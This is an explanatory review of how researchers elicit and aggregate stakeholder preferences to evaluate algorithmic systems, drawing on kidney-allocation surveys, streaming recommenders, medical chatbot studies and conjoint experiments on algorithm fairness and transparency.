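# Stakeholder preferences in the evaluation of algorithmic systems: whose they are, whether they last and how to measure them

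## What it means to evaluate a system by people's preferences

An algorithmic system is software that ranks, scores, allocates or advises. It may order the posts in a news feed, score families for a child-welfare agency, match donated organs to patients or answer a medical question in a chat window. Engineers can test such software for speed, cost and often accuracy, but some of the questions it handles, such as which of two patients ought to get a kidney, have no correct answer to check against. Researchers and developers therefore ask people what they want from the system, or watch what people choose, and judge the system by how closely its output matches those preferences. Developers can also train a system on the same kind of answers, so the same surveys often provide both the training data and the evidence for judging the system.

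The preferences that bear on a system are those of its stakeholders, the people who use it, run it, pay for it or are affected by it. A stakeholder's position is their relation to the system, such as applicant, caseworker or manager, and it determines what they can gain, lose and see. In a kidney exchange, for example, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Borg and colleagues, 2020) counts patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff among the stakeholders. The patients have the most to lose, and few of them will ever see the software.

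People disagree about whose preferences an evaluation should include. Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Stakeholder Participation in AI*, compare several design traditions. User-centred design consults end users, while service design brings in other people whom the service affects. Value-sensitive design also considers the moral values of indirect stakeholders, and some scholars complain that this makes the task too large to manage. But if non-users are left out, a system can please its users while harming other people. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) argues for limits on what users can get a system to do to non-users. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1* (2020), on the human rights impacts of algorithmic systems, starts from rights that states owe to everyone within their jurisdiction, whether or not they use a given system.

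### Two patients and one kidney

Much of the research on moral preferences and software uses a single setting, the allocation of donated kidneys. A donated kidney often suits more than one patient, and there are not enough kidneys for everyone who needs one. The recipient typically gains decades of life, while the others keep waiting and may get sicker or die. In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network keeps the national registry and designs the allocation policy, and software already helps with the matching (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*).

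Researchers turn this shortage into a pairwise comparison, a question that shows two options and asks which one to choose. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked volunteers from an online panel which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. One of their pairs looked like this:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
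| Years of life gained from the transplant | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly hours able to work afterwards | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | underweight | obese |

The 52 people in the analysis chose Patient A 52.9% of the time. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a later and larger survey that described each patient by eight features: child dependents, years of life gained, alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis, past violent crimes, obesity, hours of work per week after the transplant, years on the waiting list, and the chance of organ rejection. The list was deliberately mixed to include both features a doctor can estimate, such as the chance of rejection, and features such as past violent crimes, where medical training doesn't qualify anyone to decide whether they should count.

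### What people say, what they choose and what they would think on reflection

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective, comparative evaluation, in which a particular person ranks one thing above another. Evaluators can look for a person's stated preference (what they say they want), revealed preference (what their behaviour suggests they want) or considered preference (what they would want after careful reflection), and the three can differ.

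Revealed and stated preferences can differ over how a news feed should be ordered. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter (now X) with 806 of its users (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). For each user they collected the ten tweets that the platform's ranking put first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked whether the user wanted to see more tweets like each one. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with its ranking than with the chronological order, so revealed preference favoured the ranking. Stated preference favoured the ranking by only 0.06 standard deviations overall, and for political tweets it favoured the chronological order by 0.18, which is also a small difference.

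Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 young Americans who said they wanted high-quality information but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The interviewees blamed feeds that prioritize engagement over quality. The study cannot show how common this gap between stated preferences and behavior is, because the researchers screened out the four people who did not have it.

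Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives several reasons not to simply trust what people do over what they say. Many different sets of goals can explain the same behaviour, so inferring preferences from choices requires contestable assumptions about how rational people are. People also choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction for example, and some want to harm others. Behaviour is also informative only about situations that people actually meet, which excludes rare ones such as emergencies. This last problem is acute in kidney allocation, because hardly anyone outside a transplant service has ever decided who gets a kidney. Researchers therefore have no behaviour to observe and have to ask people instead. A click on one of two invented patients is better treated as a stated preference in the form of a choice, since no patient gains or loses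 a kidney by it, although some of the kidney researchers call it a revealed preference.

Considered preferences seem to be what an evaluator wants to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines them as the preferences a person would have after thorough deliberation, with all the relevant information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. Nobody can observe these preferences, and according to the encyclopedia, there is no easy way to work them out from a person's actual preferences and circumstances. Gabriel adds that anyone who tries must apply a corrective filter to what people say and do, and that even a well-informed, clear-headed person can want something cruel.

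Many researchers use survey answers as a proxy for people's considered views, on the theory that people reflect more when answering a question than when scrolling. This theory is only partly convincing. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by users' stated preferences, the new feed was less hostile, but mostly because it dropped attacks on the reader's own political side. Attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more broadly that people build their preferences out of values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence about those things but a poor final target.

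### Why a moral judgment should not change like a taste

People expect moral judgments to be more consistent than tastes. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) compares a diner who orders pasta one day and pizza the next with someone who calls capital punishment immoral one day and denies it the next, having learned nothing in between. Only the second person seems to owe an explanation.

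If someone makes two incompatible judgments about the same act in the same circumstances, at least one is wrong. Without an independent way to tell which, an outsider has no good reason to rely on either. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong liken this to a disagreement between two equally competent people, except that both judgments come from the same person, so neither can be dismissed as coming from a worse judge.

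A judgment that changes for no reason is weak evidence of any value behind it. An evaluator who records a vote for Patient A hopes to learn that the respondent cares about, say, time on the waiting list. If the same respondent would have picked Patient B a day later, the vote may reflect only a mood. Boerstler and colleagues argue that wavering between a candy bar and fruit does little harm, but that a passing whim is a bad basis for a policy on kidneys.

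Many changes in judgment are reasonable. A promise that someone ought to keep may become one they ought to break if keeping it would cause great harm. People also change their minds when they meet a good counter-argument or notice that a judgment conflicts with a principle they hold, and philosophers generally approve. These changes differ from the troubling ones in the reasons behind them, which a list of choices does not include. Many surveys also mix tastes with moral judgments. A reader's liking for football posts is a taste, and the same reader's objection to posts that spread falsehoods is closer to a moral judgment, but a question such as "do you want to see more like this?" records both in the same way.

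### One survey, given once

Researchers usually recruit a sample, often of users or of volunteers from an online panel, and ask each person a set of questions in one session. They then average the answers, or fit one statistical model to all of them, and take the result as what people want. Boerstler and colleagues observe that AI researchers almost always give such surveys only once. Freedman and colleagues pooled every respondent's pairwise choices into a single set of priority scores for kidney patients. They offered this as a proof of concept and advised against using the scores in a real exchange. A follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), objected that a single set of scores assumes that people mostly agree, although the survey's respondents had differed a great deal.

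An average can hide whether people disagree with each other or are individually undecided. Suppose a survey asks each person once to choose between the two patients in the table, and 53% choose Patient A. About half the public may firmly favour A and the rest firmly favour B, or nobody may have a firm view and everyone may choose almost at random. Asking each person only once gives the same result in both cases.

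To judge a system by a measure of people's preferences, an evaluator has to assume that the researchers asked the right people, that the question captured their views, that those views will last, and that nobody disputes the system's purpose.

An evaluation based on people's preferences has to ask the right people. The respondents in the kidney study were members of the public with no immediate stake in the outcome, and Boerstler and colleagues accept that doctors or patients might answer differently. Delgado and colleagues analysed 56 publications on participatory AI and interviewed 12 people who had written them. They found that those who ran a project often, if not always, decided who counted as a stakeholder. Some projects used stand-ins for stakeholders. One, on educational software for children, asked educators to think as if they were the children.

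Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States about a series of choices over which patient should get a kidney. Ten of them used thresholds or other rules in which a feature's weight varied, whereas the standard models add up features with fixed weights. Six were unsure of their judgments and said that more information about the patients might change their decision. A forced choice between two patients records neither the rule a person used nor how unsure they were. It also doesn't show whether the person had no opinion on the question (a non-attitude) or formed a preference while answering (a constructed preference).

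A preference can be stable in two ways. Temporal stability means giving the same answer to the same question at different times, and contextual stability means giving the same answer when wording, format or setting changes in ways that should not matter. Four of the 20 interviewees changed an opinion within a single conversation, and the kidney surveys repeated the same pairs to the same people on different days to measure how often answers change. The practical risk from changing preferences grows the longer a system is in use. In one project that Delgado and colleagues describe, a stakeholder trained a model of their own values, and the model will keep voting on how to allocate resources for an unspecified time, even if the stakeholder's preferences change.

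Swapping the two patients from left to right should not change a person's answer, but adding an option sometimes should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a visitor who would rather stay at a friend's for tea than go home, but who leaves in a hurry when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The reversal is sensible because the visitor has learned something about the friend from the offer. A stable answer isn't necessarily a good one, either. Gabriel, following the economist Amartya Sen, points out that people who have lived with deprivation may come to want less because they expect less, and they could give the same modest answer every year.

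**An undisputed purpose.** The kidney question presupposes that someone should rank these two patients on these features. A respondent who would prefer a lottery, or who thinks a criminal record has no place on the list, still has to pick A or B. Interviews can reveal reservations that pairwise choices cannot. Of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed, 13 thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, but 17 wanted cautious use with significant human oversight. Several public-sector interviewees in the study by Delgado and colleagues worked under legislation that required AI risk-assessment tools, so stakeholders could discuss how to use the tool but not whether to have one. A survey in those conditions can show which version of the tool people like best, but an evaluator could easily mistake the result for support for the tool.

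## Judging one system from several positions

A music-streaming service picks songs for listeners, but other people also depend on what it picks. Songwriters earn royalties when people play their songs, record labels study listening trends to plan new products, and concert venues want to know which artists will sell tickets. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues use this hypothetical case in *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) to discuss recommender systems, the software that suggests songs, products or jobs. They observe that researchers have evaluated these systems almost exclusively from the end user's position. They instead propose multistakeholder evaluation, which assesses a system for several groups. An evaluator can do this even if the developers had only one group in mind.

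### Building the evaluation

The evaluator starts by listing the positions. Burke and colleagues suggest talking first to the organisation that runs the system, because its staff know who receives the recommendations and who supplies the items, and its lawyers know which regulators matter. Suppliers can then identify people further upstream, such as songwriters, and users can identify people downstream. For example, if a teacher uses software to choose children's books, the children are downstream because they receive the books without using the software. Burke and colleagues also include third parties, such as a government agency that checks job recommendations for discrimination.

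For the streaming service, the list might look like this, with goals and measures adapted from Burke and colleagues:

| Position | What they want | What an evaluator could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Listener | enjoyment, wellbeing, personal development | ratings, reviews, sharing |
| Songwriter | income, recognition | royalties, inclusion in playlists |
| Record label | income, a growing market | revenue, exposure |
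| Streaming service | income, loyal customers | revenue, customer retention |
| Concert venue | income, help with scheduling | ticket sales, feedback from concertgoers |

Next, the evaluator asks what people in each position can gain or lose, usually through interviews, focus groups or surveys. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (Cheng, Bullock and colleagues, 2021) shows what can go wrong without this step. A tool for scheduling school start times in Boston was meant to cut the cost of buses, improve racial equity and suit the sleep patterns of students of different ages. But the proposed times would have burdened families with children at several schools, especially lower-income parents with inflexible working hours, and the tool failed for lack of support. Listing "parents" as a single position might not have revealed the problem, because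 parents with one child had much less to lose.

The evaluator then needs measures, and because some goals take years to observe, Burke and colleagues show how to build a short-term substitute. Suppose a musician wants the service to help them find an audience. The evaluator counts the people outside the musician's current audience who were recommended one of their songs and listened to all of it, then divides by the size of the current audience. A musician with 2,000 regular listeners and 100 such newcomers scores 0.05. A star with 2 million regular listeners and 20,000 newcomers scores only 0.01, but most people already know the star's music, so the low score may not matter. Burke and colleagues therefore want people in each position to check whether a high score on the measures meant for them corresponds to a result they would call good.

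Other goals are harder to turn into a number. *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2022) breaks each broad value into criteria and gives concrete signs that a system meets them. For example, one criterion for privacy is that people consent to the use of their data, and a sign of this is a written declaration of consent. The signs can be numbers (such as error rates), practices (such as a procedure for complaints) or documents (such as a statement of how long a company keeps data). Yurrita and colleagues arrange the values in a circle, with values that tend to conflict on opposite sides. Privacy is opposite explainability because explaining how a system works can reveal information that someone wants to protect.

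The running example is software that accepts or refuses applications for life insurance. The developers choose values, criteria and signs, then work out which stakeholders should discuss the conflicts. They also decide how to present the evidence to each stakeholder, because an applicant may need something other than the table of error rates that an engineer can read.

Yurrita and colleagues bring in the stakeholders at the fourth of five steps, whereas Burke and colleagues begin with them. By the fourth step, somebody has already decided which values count. The insurance software also uses the medical history of applicants' families, so an applicant's sister could have a stake in its privacy rules. If the developers choose the criteria before consulting her, she can only comment on their choices.

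Once the measures are chosen, the evaluator scores the system on each one and reports the scores side by side. Burke and colleagues think this is enough for some purposes and treat aggregation, the step that combines the scores into one, as optional. They illustrate the danger of a single score with a simulated shop that can recommend only items whose predicted user rating is above a threshold. At a threshold of 4.9 out of 5, users see very relevant items but the shop has few profitable ones to choose from. At 3.0, the shop can push profitable items but users reject many of them. Profit peaks at 4.5. An evaluator who reported only profit would call 4.5 the best setting, although users would get more relevant recommendations at 4.9.

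### Letting each group use its own criteria

Multi-actor multi-criteria analysis is an older method for group decisions, with applications in transport and logistics. Huang (2022), in *Stakeholder Involvement in Decision Making*, contrasts it with methods that produce one ranking from criteria that everyone has first agreed on. In the multi-actor method, each group chooses its own criteria, decides how much each one matters and scores the same options. One chart then shows every group's results, and representatives of the groups discuss them.

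Suppose a streaming service is comparing its current ranking with a version that promotes newer artists. With invented scores out of 10, the analysis might look like this:

| Group and criterion | Weight | Current ranking | Newer-artist version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners: enjoyment | 0.8 | 8 | 6 |
| Listeners: variety | 0.2 | 4 | 9 |
| Listeners' total | | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| Artists: new listeners reached | 0.6 | 3 | 7 |
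| Artists: royalties | 0.4 | 5 | 5 |
| Artists' total | | 3.8 | 6.2 |

Each total is the sum of the scores, each multiplied by its weight. Listeners prefer the current ranking by 0.6 points, and artists prefer the new version by 2.4. The two groups scored different things, and there is no fixed rate for converting points of enjoyment into points of reach, so the larger difference does not show that the artists' gain outweighs the listeners' loss. Any rule for weighting the groups against each other needs a separate justification.

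The table is still useful without such a rule. It shows that listeners object to losing enjoyment but like the extra variety, so the service could look for a third option, such as promoting newer artists only to listeners who ask for variety. Huang argues that groups who see each other's interests in this way may be more willing to compromise.

### How a pooled average hides a small group

Many evaluators average everyone's ratings. Suppose 100 patients rate a medical chatbot 4.5 out of 5 on average, and 5 clinicians rate it 2.8. The pooled mean is (100 × 4.5 + 5 × 2.8) / 105, or about 4.42. A reader who sees only that number would think nearly everyone likes the chatbot. If all five clinicians gave it the lowest possible rating of 1, the pooled mean would still be 4.33.

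The pooled mean also depends on whom the evaluator recruited. With 100 clinicians and 5 patients, and each group's opinions unchanged, it would be 2.88. The verdict would drop from very good to mediocre even though the chatbot is the same.

Reporting the two means separately fixes this problem, but a group's mean can also hide disagreement within the group. Ratings of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 2 from five clinicians have a mean of 2.8, and so do ratings of 5, 5, 2, 1 and 1. The first five clinicians agree that the chatbot is mediocre, while in the second group two think it is excellent and two think it is terrible, and the evaluator should first find out why. A useful report therefore gives each group's size and the spread of its ratings as well as its mean.

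### Patients and clinicians

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how often people in different positions disagree about the same system. The researchers, who work at Google, tested chatbots that help people prepare for a doctor's appointment. They ran the large study in the Google Health app from November 2025 to May 2026, with adults in the United States.

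They randomly assigned each participant to a plain chatbot or to one of two versions of an agent that guided them through a structured preparation. All three used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with different instructions. The analysis covered 802 people and 866 conversations. After 460 of the conversations, participants answered five questions, including how prepared they felt and how satisfied they were. Three primary-care clinicians rated 272 completed conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them. They rated up to five parts of the preparation on safety, appropriateness, comprehensiveness and fit with the patient's situation.

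For conversations that both patients and clinicians had rated, Tan and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between patients' answers to each survey question and each clinician rating. This correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 when one rating doesn't tend to rise or fall with the other. Nearly all the correlations were between −0.3 and 0.3. They conclude that patient satisfaction is not a proxy for clinical quality.

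The evidence for this is a little weaker than it sounds. The researchers tested whether correlations were above 0.3, the threshold they had set in advance for a moderate link, so weak links could still exist. The clinicians' ratings also varied little, which makes a real link hard to detect. More than 90% of the conversations in each group got favourable safety ratings throughout, and every summary in the correlation analysis got a 5 for safety, so no correlation could be calculated for that rating. Only one clinician rated each conversation, so some of the differences between ratings may come from some clinicians being stricter than others.

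Patients and clinicians did agree about which chatbot was better. Among participants who used the structured agent, 73.8% felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those who used the plain chatbot. Clinicians rated 67.2% of the structured conversations as comprehensive in every part, compared with 50.6% of the plain ones. An evaluator would therefore have chosen the same design by asking either group, but should not rely on patients' satisfaction to find individual conversations that clinicians would consider poor.

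A smaller study shows how much people's judgments of a system depend on what they can see from their position. *COACH meets QUORUM* (Ng, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a system that gives lifestyle advice to users of a Dutch diary app for cancer patients and survivors. Nineteen users rated advice based on their own diaries. Six cancer-information specialists rated 50 pieces of advice, and two developers, who also co-wrote the paper, checked a sample of statements for errors.

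Users rated the tone of the advice 4.32 out of 5, while specialists rated it 3.73, and some of the specialists found it condescending or unsympathetic. The exact size of the gap means little, because the two groups did not rate the same set of answers and there were only six specialists. But each specialist's average was below 4.32, so the gap does not come from one harsh judge.

The developers found that 21% of the claims about users' diaries did not match the data, and that 22% of the general advice went beyond the system's source material, although half of these additions were harmless, such as naming nuts and yoghurt as examples of protein-rich food. Neither the users nor the specialists seemed to notice serious errors. Ng and colleagues suggest that different backgrounds and biases may explain this. A simpler explanation for the specialists is that they could not see the diaries, for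 privacy reasons, and so could not check a claim about how someone had slept. The users could have checked, but had little reason to go back through their entries if the advice sounded right.

### When the groups judge different things

Some comparisons between positions are much looser. Chen, Meng and colleagues studied how patients and physicians in China view AI advice on type 2 diabetes in *Between Knowledge and Care* (July 2026). They asked 21 patients about their past use of AI tools and collected 784 questions the patients remembered asking. Seven physicians then helped choose 66 representative questions and scored the answers of four models (GPT-4-turbo, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and ERNIE Bot 4.5).

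The patients rated convenience highest, at 9.05 out of 10, while the physicians worried most about safety problems such as missing medication warnings. Chen and colleagues also found that patients tended to trust answers that seemed helpful and responsive, whereas physicians looked for clinical accuracy and suitable disclaimers.

However, the patients never rated the answers that the physicians scored, but recalled their experience with AI tools in general. Some of the difference between the groups could therefore come from the task. If the patients had scored the same 66 sets of answers for safety, their judgments might have been closer to the physicians', or they might not have noticed that the models left out warnings. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend a study in which both groups rate the same answers.

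The points the groups agreed on are more convincing because they came up despite the different tasks. Both groups wanted physicians to keep the final say, found the advice too generic, and thought AI handled emotions badly. Patients gave psychological support 5.10 out of 10, their lowest rating. One physician complained that a patient who says they are terrified gets "checkbox lines" in reply.

Yet the physicians did not score emotional support. They awarded up to 120 points for accuracy, safety, clarity, completeness and practical advice. They had chosen these categories and weights after reviewing the patients' questions, but the patients had no say in the choice. A model could therefore have earned a high total despite poor emotional support, which both groups considered a major weakness. This is a good reason to follow Burke and colleagues' advice to have people in each position check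 the measures before scoring begins.

### Disagreement inside a group

The child-welfare interviews by Cheng and colleagues suggest that knowing someone's position isn't enough to guess their opinion, though the studies of health advice might suggest that it is. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software scores reports of suspected child abuse to help staff decide which ones to investigate. Cheng and colleagues showed synthetic cases based on the county's data to eight social-work students, five of whom had experience in the field, and to four parents. They asked all 12 what a fair version of the software would do.

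Participants considered three definitions of fairness for attributes such as a family's race and the child's age. They most often endorsed making the software equally accurate for each group (66.7% of the time), followed by flagging the same share of each group as high-risk (43.3%) and ignoring the attribute (41.7%). The researchers found no difference in the pattern of answers between the social-work students and the parents.

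The disagreement was between individuals rather than between parents and social workers. Participants also compared 14 pairs of cases and said whether the software should prioritise one case over the other. They were unanimous on only one pair. When two cases differed only in the child's age, six people prioritised the younger child and five wanted equal priority. Some argued that a small child cannot tell anyone what is happening, and others felt that age alone should not matter.

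The study included only four parents, so it could easily have missed a real difference between the groups. For ethical reasons, Cheng and colleagues also did not interview the parents whose position matters most, those who had dealt with the county's child-welfare system. A parent who has never been investigated may think about false alarms much as a social-work student does, but might answer differently knowing that they could be the target.

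A larger planning exercise, which did not involve judging software, suggests the same thing. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) used stakeholders' preferences to rank 691 options produced by an optimisation model. It also grouped the stakeholders by how similar their rankings were. These groups did not match the stakeholder groups defined at the start, and each contained people from a mix of positions.

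Experts can also disagree with each other. In the cancer-diary study, the specialists agreed moderately about whether advice was correct but hardly at all about its tone. Individual specialists' average scores for correctness ranged from 2.75 to 4.88, so the study's picture of expert opinion would have been quite different with only one or two of them.

Huang considers this a serious problem for the multi-actor method, which usually invites a few representatives of each group to a workshop. Representatives may defend their own interests, and no single person can speak for a group as large as "citizens". Splitting people by background may not help much. Huang describes a transport survey of 674 citizens that grouped respondents by traits such as being a student or a cyclist, and doubts that its more than 400 university students all held similar opinions.

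The proposed remedy starts with a survey that asks the large group to rank the criteria by importance. Software then clusters people with similar priorities, and the organisers invite someone from each cluster. Huang does not want the survey to ask how well each option would perform, because many respondents lack the expertise to judge that without guidance.

Clustering by opinion handles groups whose members disagree, but it can overlook differences in what people have at stake. If ten wheelchair users and 500 other passengers all rank low fares first, they fall into one cluster, and its representative will probably not be a wheelchair user. An evaluator can avoid this by using positions to decide whom to recruit and what to ask them, then using the answers to see who agrees.

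Positions can also overlap. A nurse with diabetes is both a clinician and a patient, and a musician who subscribes to a streaming service is also a listener. If the evaluator makes the nurse pick one label, the results may depend on which one she picks. It is better to record every position a person holds and check whether the conclusions change when people with two positions are counted in one group instead of the other. This matters most when a group is small, since one nurse among five clinicians has a fifth of the weight in the group's average.

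### Who writes the list

All these methods require someone to decide which positions to include. Burke and colleagues begin with the organisation that runs the system, which is practical because it has the contacts and the data. But the organisation has a stake in the result, and it may not think of people whose complaints never reach it. Burke and colleagues note that platforms are often reluctant to discuss the interests of anyone other than their users. Typical datasets for testing recommender systems also contain little or nothing about other stakeholders. Practitioners who want to consult more widely often have little freedom to do so.

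Recruitment narrows the list further. Burke and colleagues suggest finding users through research panels, surveys on the website and mailing lists, which reach people who already use the system and are willing to answer questions. People who reject the system are unlikely to be on its mailing list. Chen and colleagues recruited only patients who had already used AI for their diabetes. Tan and colleagues required participants to speak English and own an Android phone, and excluded people who were pregnant or had known mental health disorders. Some of these restrictions protect participants or make a study feasible, but they limit which patients the results cover, even when the results are reported for "patients" in general.

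Organised groups have an advantage here. A record label or a professional association can send someone to a workshop and pay for their time. Listeners to obscure genres, or families who might face a child-abuse investigation, usually have no organisation that could do this.

People in other positions can sometimes point out problems on behalf of those missing from a study. In the cancer-diary study, the specialists complained 22 times that the Dutch was too difficult, while users said the advice was easy to follow. Ng and colleagues suspect that these users were better educated than cancer patients in general, whom the specialists knew from their work. If so, the specialists caught a problem that the users could not have reported, although they were still guessing, since nobody had asked the patients they were speaking for.

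Burke and colleagues encourage researchers to publish how they identified and consulted stakeholders. A list of the positions that no participant held would be just as useful to readers. Cheng and colleagues provide one, reporting that they interviewed no children, no parents with experience of the county's child-welfare system, and too few of the supervisors and administrators who run such a service.

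## Turning answers into a measured preference

After deciding whom to consult, an evaluator needs a way to draw out each person's preference, which researchers call elicitation. The evaluator might ask people to choose between two options, ask how much each criterion matters, or listen while people talk through a decision. These methods produce clicks, numbers or sentences, which the evaluator must then convert into a form they can compare with a system's output.

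### Working out weights from choices

A pairwise comparison, such as the choice between two kidney patients, is easy to answer. But a list of picks doesn't tell anyone what to do with the next two patients, so researchers use the picks to estimate how much weight a person gives to each feature. They often do this with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each option has a score, and the bigger its lead over the other option, the more likely people are to choose it. In the kidney surveys, a patient's score can be a weighted sum of their features. If P is the chance of choosing Patient A over Patient B, then:

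log(P / (1 − P)) = w₁ × (difference in feature 1) + w₂ × (difference in feature 2) + …

The left side is the log-odds of choosing A, each w is a weight, and each difference is A's value minus B's. Suppose someone's weights are 0.10 for each year of life gained and 0.30 for each dependent. Patient A would gain 5 more years than Patient B, but B has one more dependent. A's lead is 5 × 0.10 − 1 × 0.30 = 0.2, and the chance of choosing A is 1 / (1 + e^−0.2), or about 55%. The same weights give these results for other pairs:

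| Pair | A's lead | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| A gains 3 more years, B has 1 more dependent | 0 | 50% |
| A gains 5 more years, B has 1 more dependent | 0.2 | 55% |
| A gains 5 more years, same dependents | 0.5 | 62% |
| A gains 20 more years, same dependents | 2.0 | 88% |

In a real survey, the evaluator starts with the recorded choices and uses software to find the weights that make them most probable. The evaluator can then use those weights to predict choices between patients who were not in the survey. The weights also imply an exchange rate. In this example, one dependent counts as much as three years of life.

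The exchange rate is easier to interpret than the weights. Someone with weights of 1.00 and 3.00 would also trade three years for one dependent, but in the 55% pair, A would lead by 2.0 and they would choose it 88% of the time. The choices alone therefore don't show whether someone with small weights cares little about the features or cares but answers erratically.

### Why near-ties are hard to measure

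A 55% chance is hard to distinguish from a 50% chance. If 100 people with these weights each answered the question once, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way. Reducing that to 5 points would take nearly 400 answers, and it isn't useful to ask one person the same question that many times.

The model avoids this problem by learning the weights from many different pairs, but small errors in those weights can then greatly affect its predictions for near-ties, where a hospital would most want guidance. If the true weight of a dependent is 0.60 instead of 0.30, the 55% falls to about 48% and Patient B becomes the more likely choice. The same error would barely matter if Patient A stood to gain 20 more years.

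A tie can also mean different things. The model gives a 50% chance when two patients are identical, and also when one would gain 9 more years and the other has 3 more dependents. Many people would be indifferent in the first case and torn in the second. Keswani and colleagues' interviews included two pairs that respondents in earlier research had found difficult and had often answered differently on different occasions. Of the 20 interviewees, 14 chose Patient A in one pair and 12 in the other, but the sample is too small to distinguish either split clearly from an even one. One interviewee chose A but said they "wouldn't sleep well" after making the decision, and that answer would count in the model as an ordinary vote for A.

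### Conjoint surveys

A conjoint survey shows people options with several attributes, which the researchers vary at random or according to a statistical plan. Respondents choose an option, and the researchers use these choices to estimate how much each attribute adds to an option's appeal. Market researchers developed the method because people often can't say accurately which features of a product they value. The method also makes people give up one good thing for another, whereas a respondent who rates attributes one at a time can call all of them very important.

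König, Felfeli and colleagues (2022), in *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement*, used this method with more than 3,000 people from representative German samples. Respondents saw ten sets of options, each with two versions of an algorithm and the option of having no algorithm. In the first study, which recruited about 600 people, the algorithm predicted burglaries. The versions differed in four ways:

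- **Stakeholder involvement:** none, asking stakeholders for their opinions, or asking for their consent.
- **Transparency:** only the developer understands how the algorithm works, the organisation using it also has some insight, or independent experts test it thoroughly.
- **Effectiveness:** the algorithm predicts 5%, 10% or 15% of burglaries.
- **Cost:** 6, 12 or 18 euros per household per year.

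Effectiveness had the strongest influence. Each extra percentage point added about 0.15 to an algorithm's score, so one that predicted 10% of burglaries scored 0.75 higher than one that predicted 5%. By the formula above, about 68% of the people who chose one of these two algorithms would choose the better predictor, other things being equal. Respondents valued insight for the police about as much as 4.5 percentage points of effectiveness, and they valued testing by independent experts no more than this weaker kind of transparency.

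The second study recruited 2,661 people and added an algorithm that predicts skin cancer. Some respondents saw detection rates of 5% to 15%, and others saw 85% to 95%. Transparency was worth about 4 points in the low range and a little over 6 in the high range. König and colleagues conclude that people will trade away transparency and stakeholder involvement for small gains in effectiveness.

But these gains are larger than they may look. Adding 4.5 percentage points to a rate of 5% nearly doubles the number of burglaries predicted, and raising detection from 85% to 91% cuts missed cancers from 15 in 100 to 9. People who demand gains this large before giving up transparency seem to value it quite highly. Respondents also saw no figures for false alarms, though an algorithm that flagged every street every day would predict every burglary and still be useless to the police.

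The respondents who saw the low detection rates were no more inclined to reject the algorithms than those who saw the high ones. For skin cancer, people were about as willing to accept software that misses at least 85 cancers in 100 as software that misses at most 15. König and colleagues take this as a sign that people have no clear standard for adequate performance. The survey can show which of two algorithms people prefer, but it is poor evidence that they would consider either good enough.

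### Fairness in choices and in words

In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, Bansak and Paulson (2024) ran a larger conjoint survey of 9,030 US adults. Each respondent saw ten pairs of decision-makers and chose one from each pair. The decision-makers were either judges and algorithms that decide whether defendants stay in jail before trial, or bank managers and algorithms that decide on loans. Some respondents compared two humans, some two algorithms, and the rest a human with an algorithm.

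The profiles gave three error rates, each drawn at random. In the jail scenario these were the share of defendants who committed a crime after a mistaken release, and the shares of low-risk white and minority defendants wrongly kept in jail (the false positive rates). Bansak and Paulson defined unfairness as the gap between the two false positive rates. They fitted a model in which each coefficient is a change in the probability of being chosen. Multiplying their coefficients by the range of each measure shows roughly how much a decision-maker loses by going from the best possible value to the worst, with the other measures held fixed:

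| Measure | Jail scenario | Loan scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Crime or loan default rate | 44 points | 43 points |
| False positive rate, minority group | 32 points | 36 points |
| False positive rate, white group | 24 points | 26 points |
| Gap between the two groups | 8 points | 8 points |

The two columns are very similar, although the rates ran from 10% to 50% in the jail scenario and from 0% to 10% in the loan scenario. A single percentage point therefore counted about four times as much for loans. It is more likely that respondents judged each rate against the others they had seen, much as König's respondents seem to have done, than that they care that much more about each point for loans. An evaluator should be careful about applying such weights to a system whose error rates fall outside the survey's range.

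Fairness mattered least in people's choices but ranked higher when the researchers asked about it directly. In the jail scenario, 26% named equal false positive rates as the top priority, compared with 20% who named low false positive rates. For loans, the figures were 24% and 18%. Bansak and Paulson suggest that people support fairness more in principle than in practice, or that some said what they thought they ought to say. Whatever priority people named, the gap in false positive rates had only a small effect on their choices.

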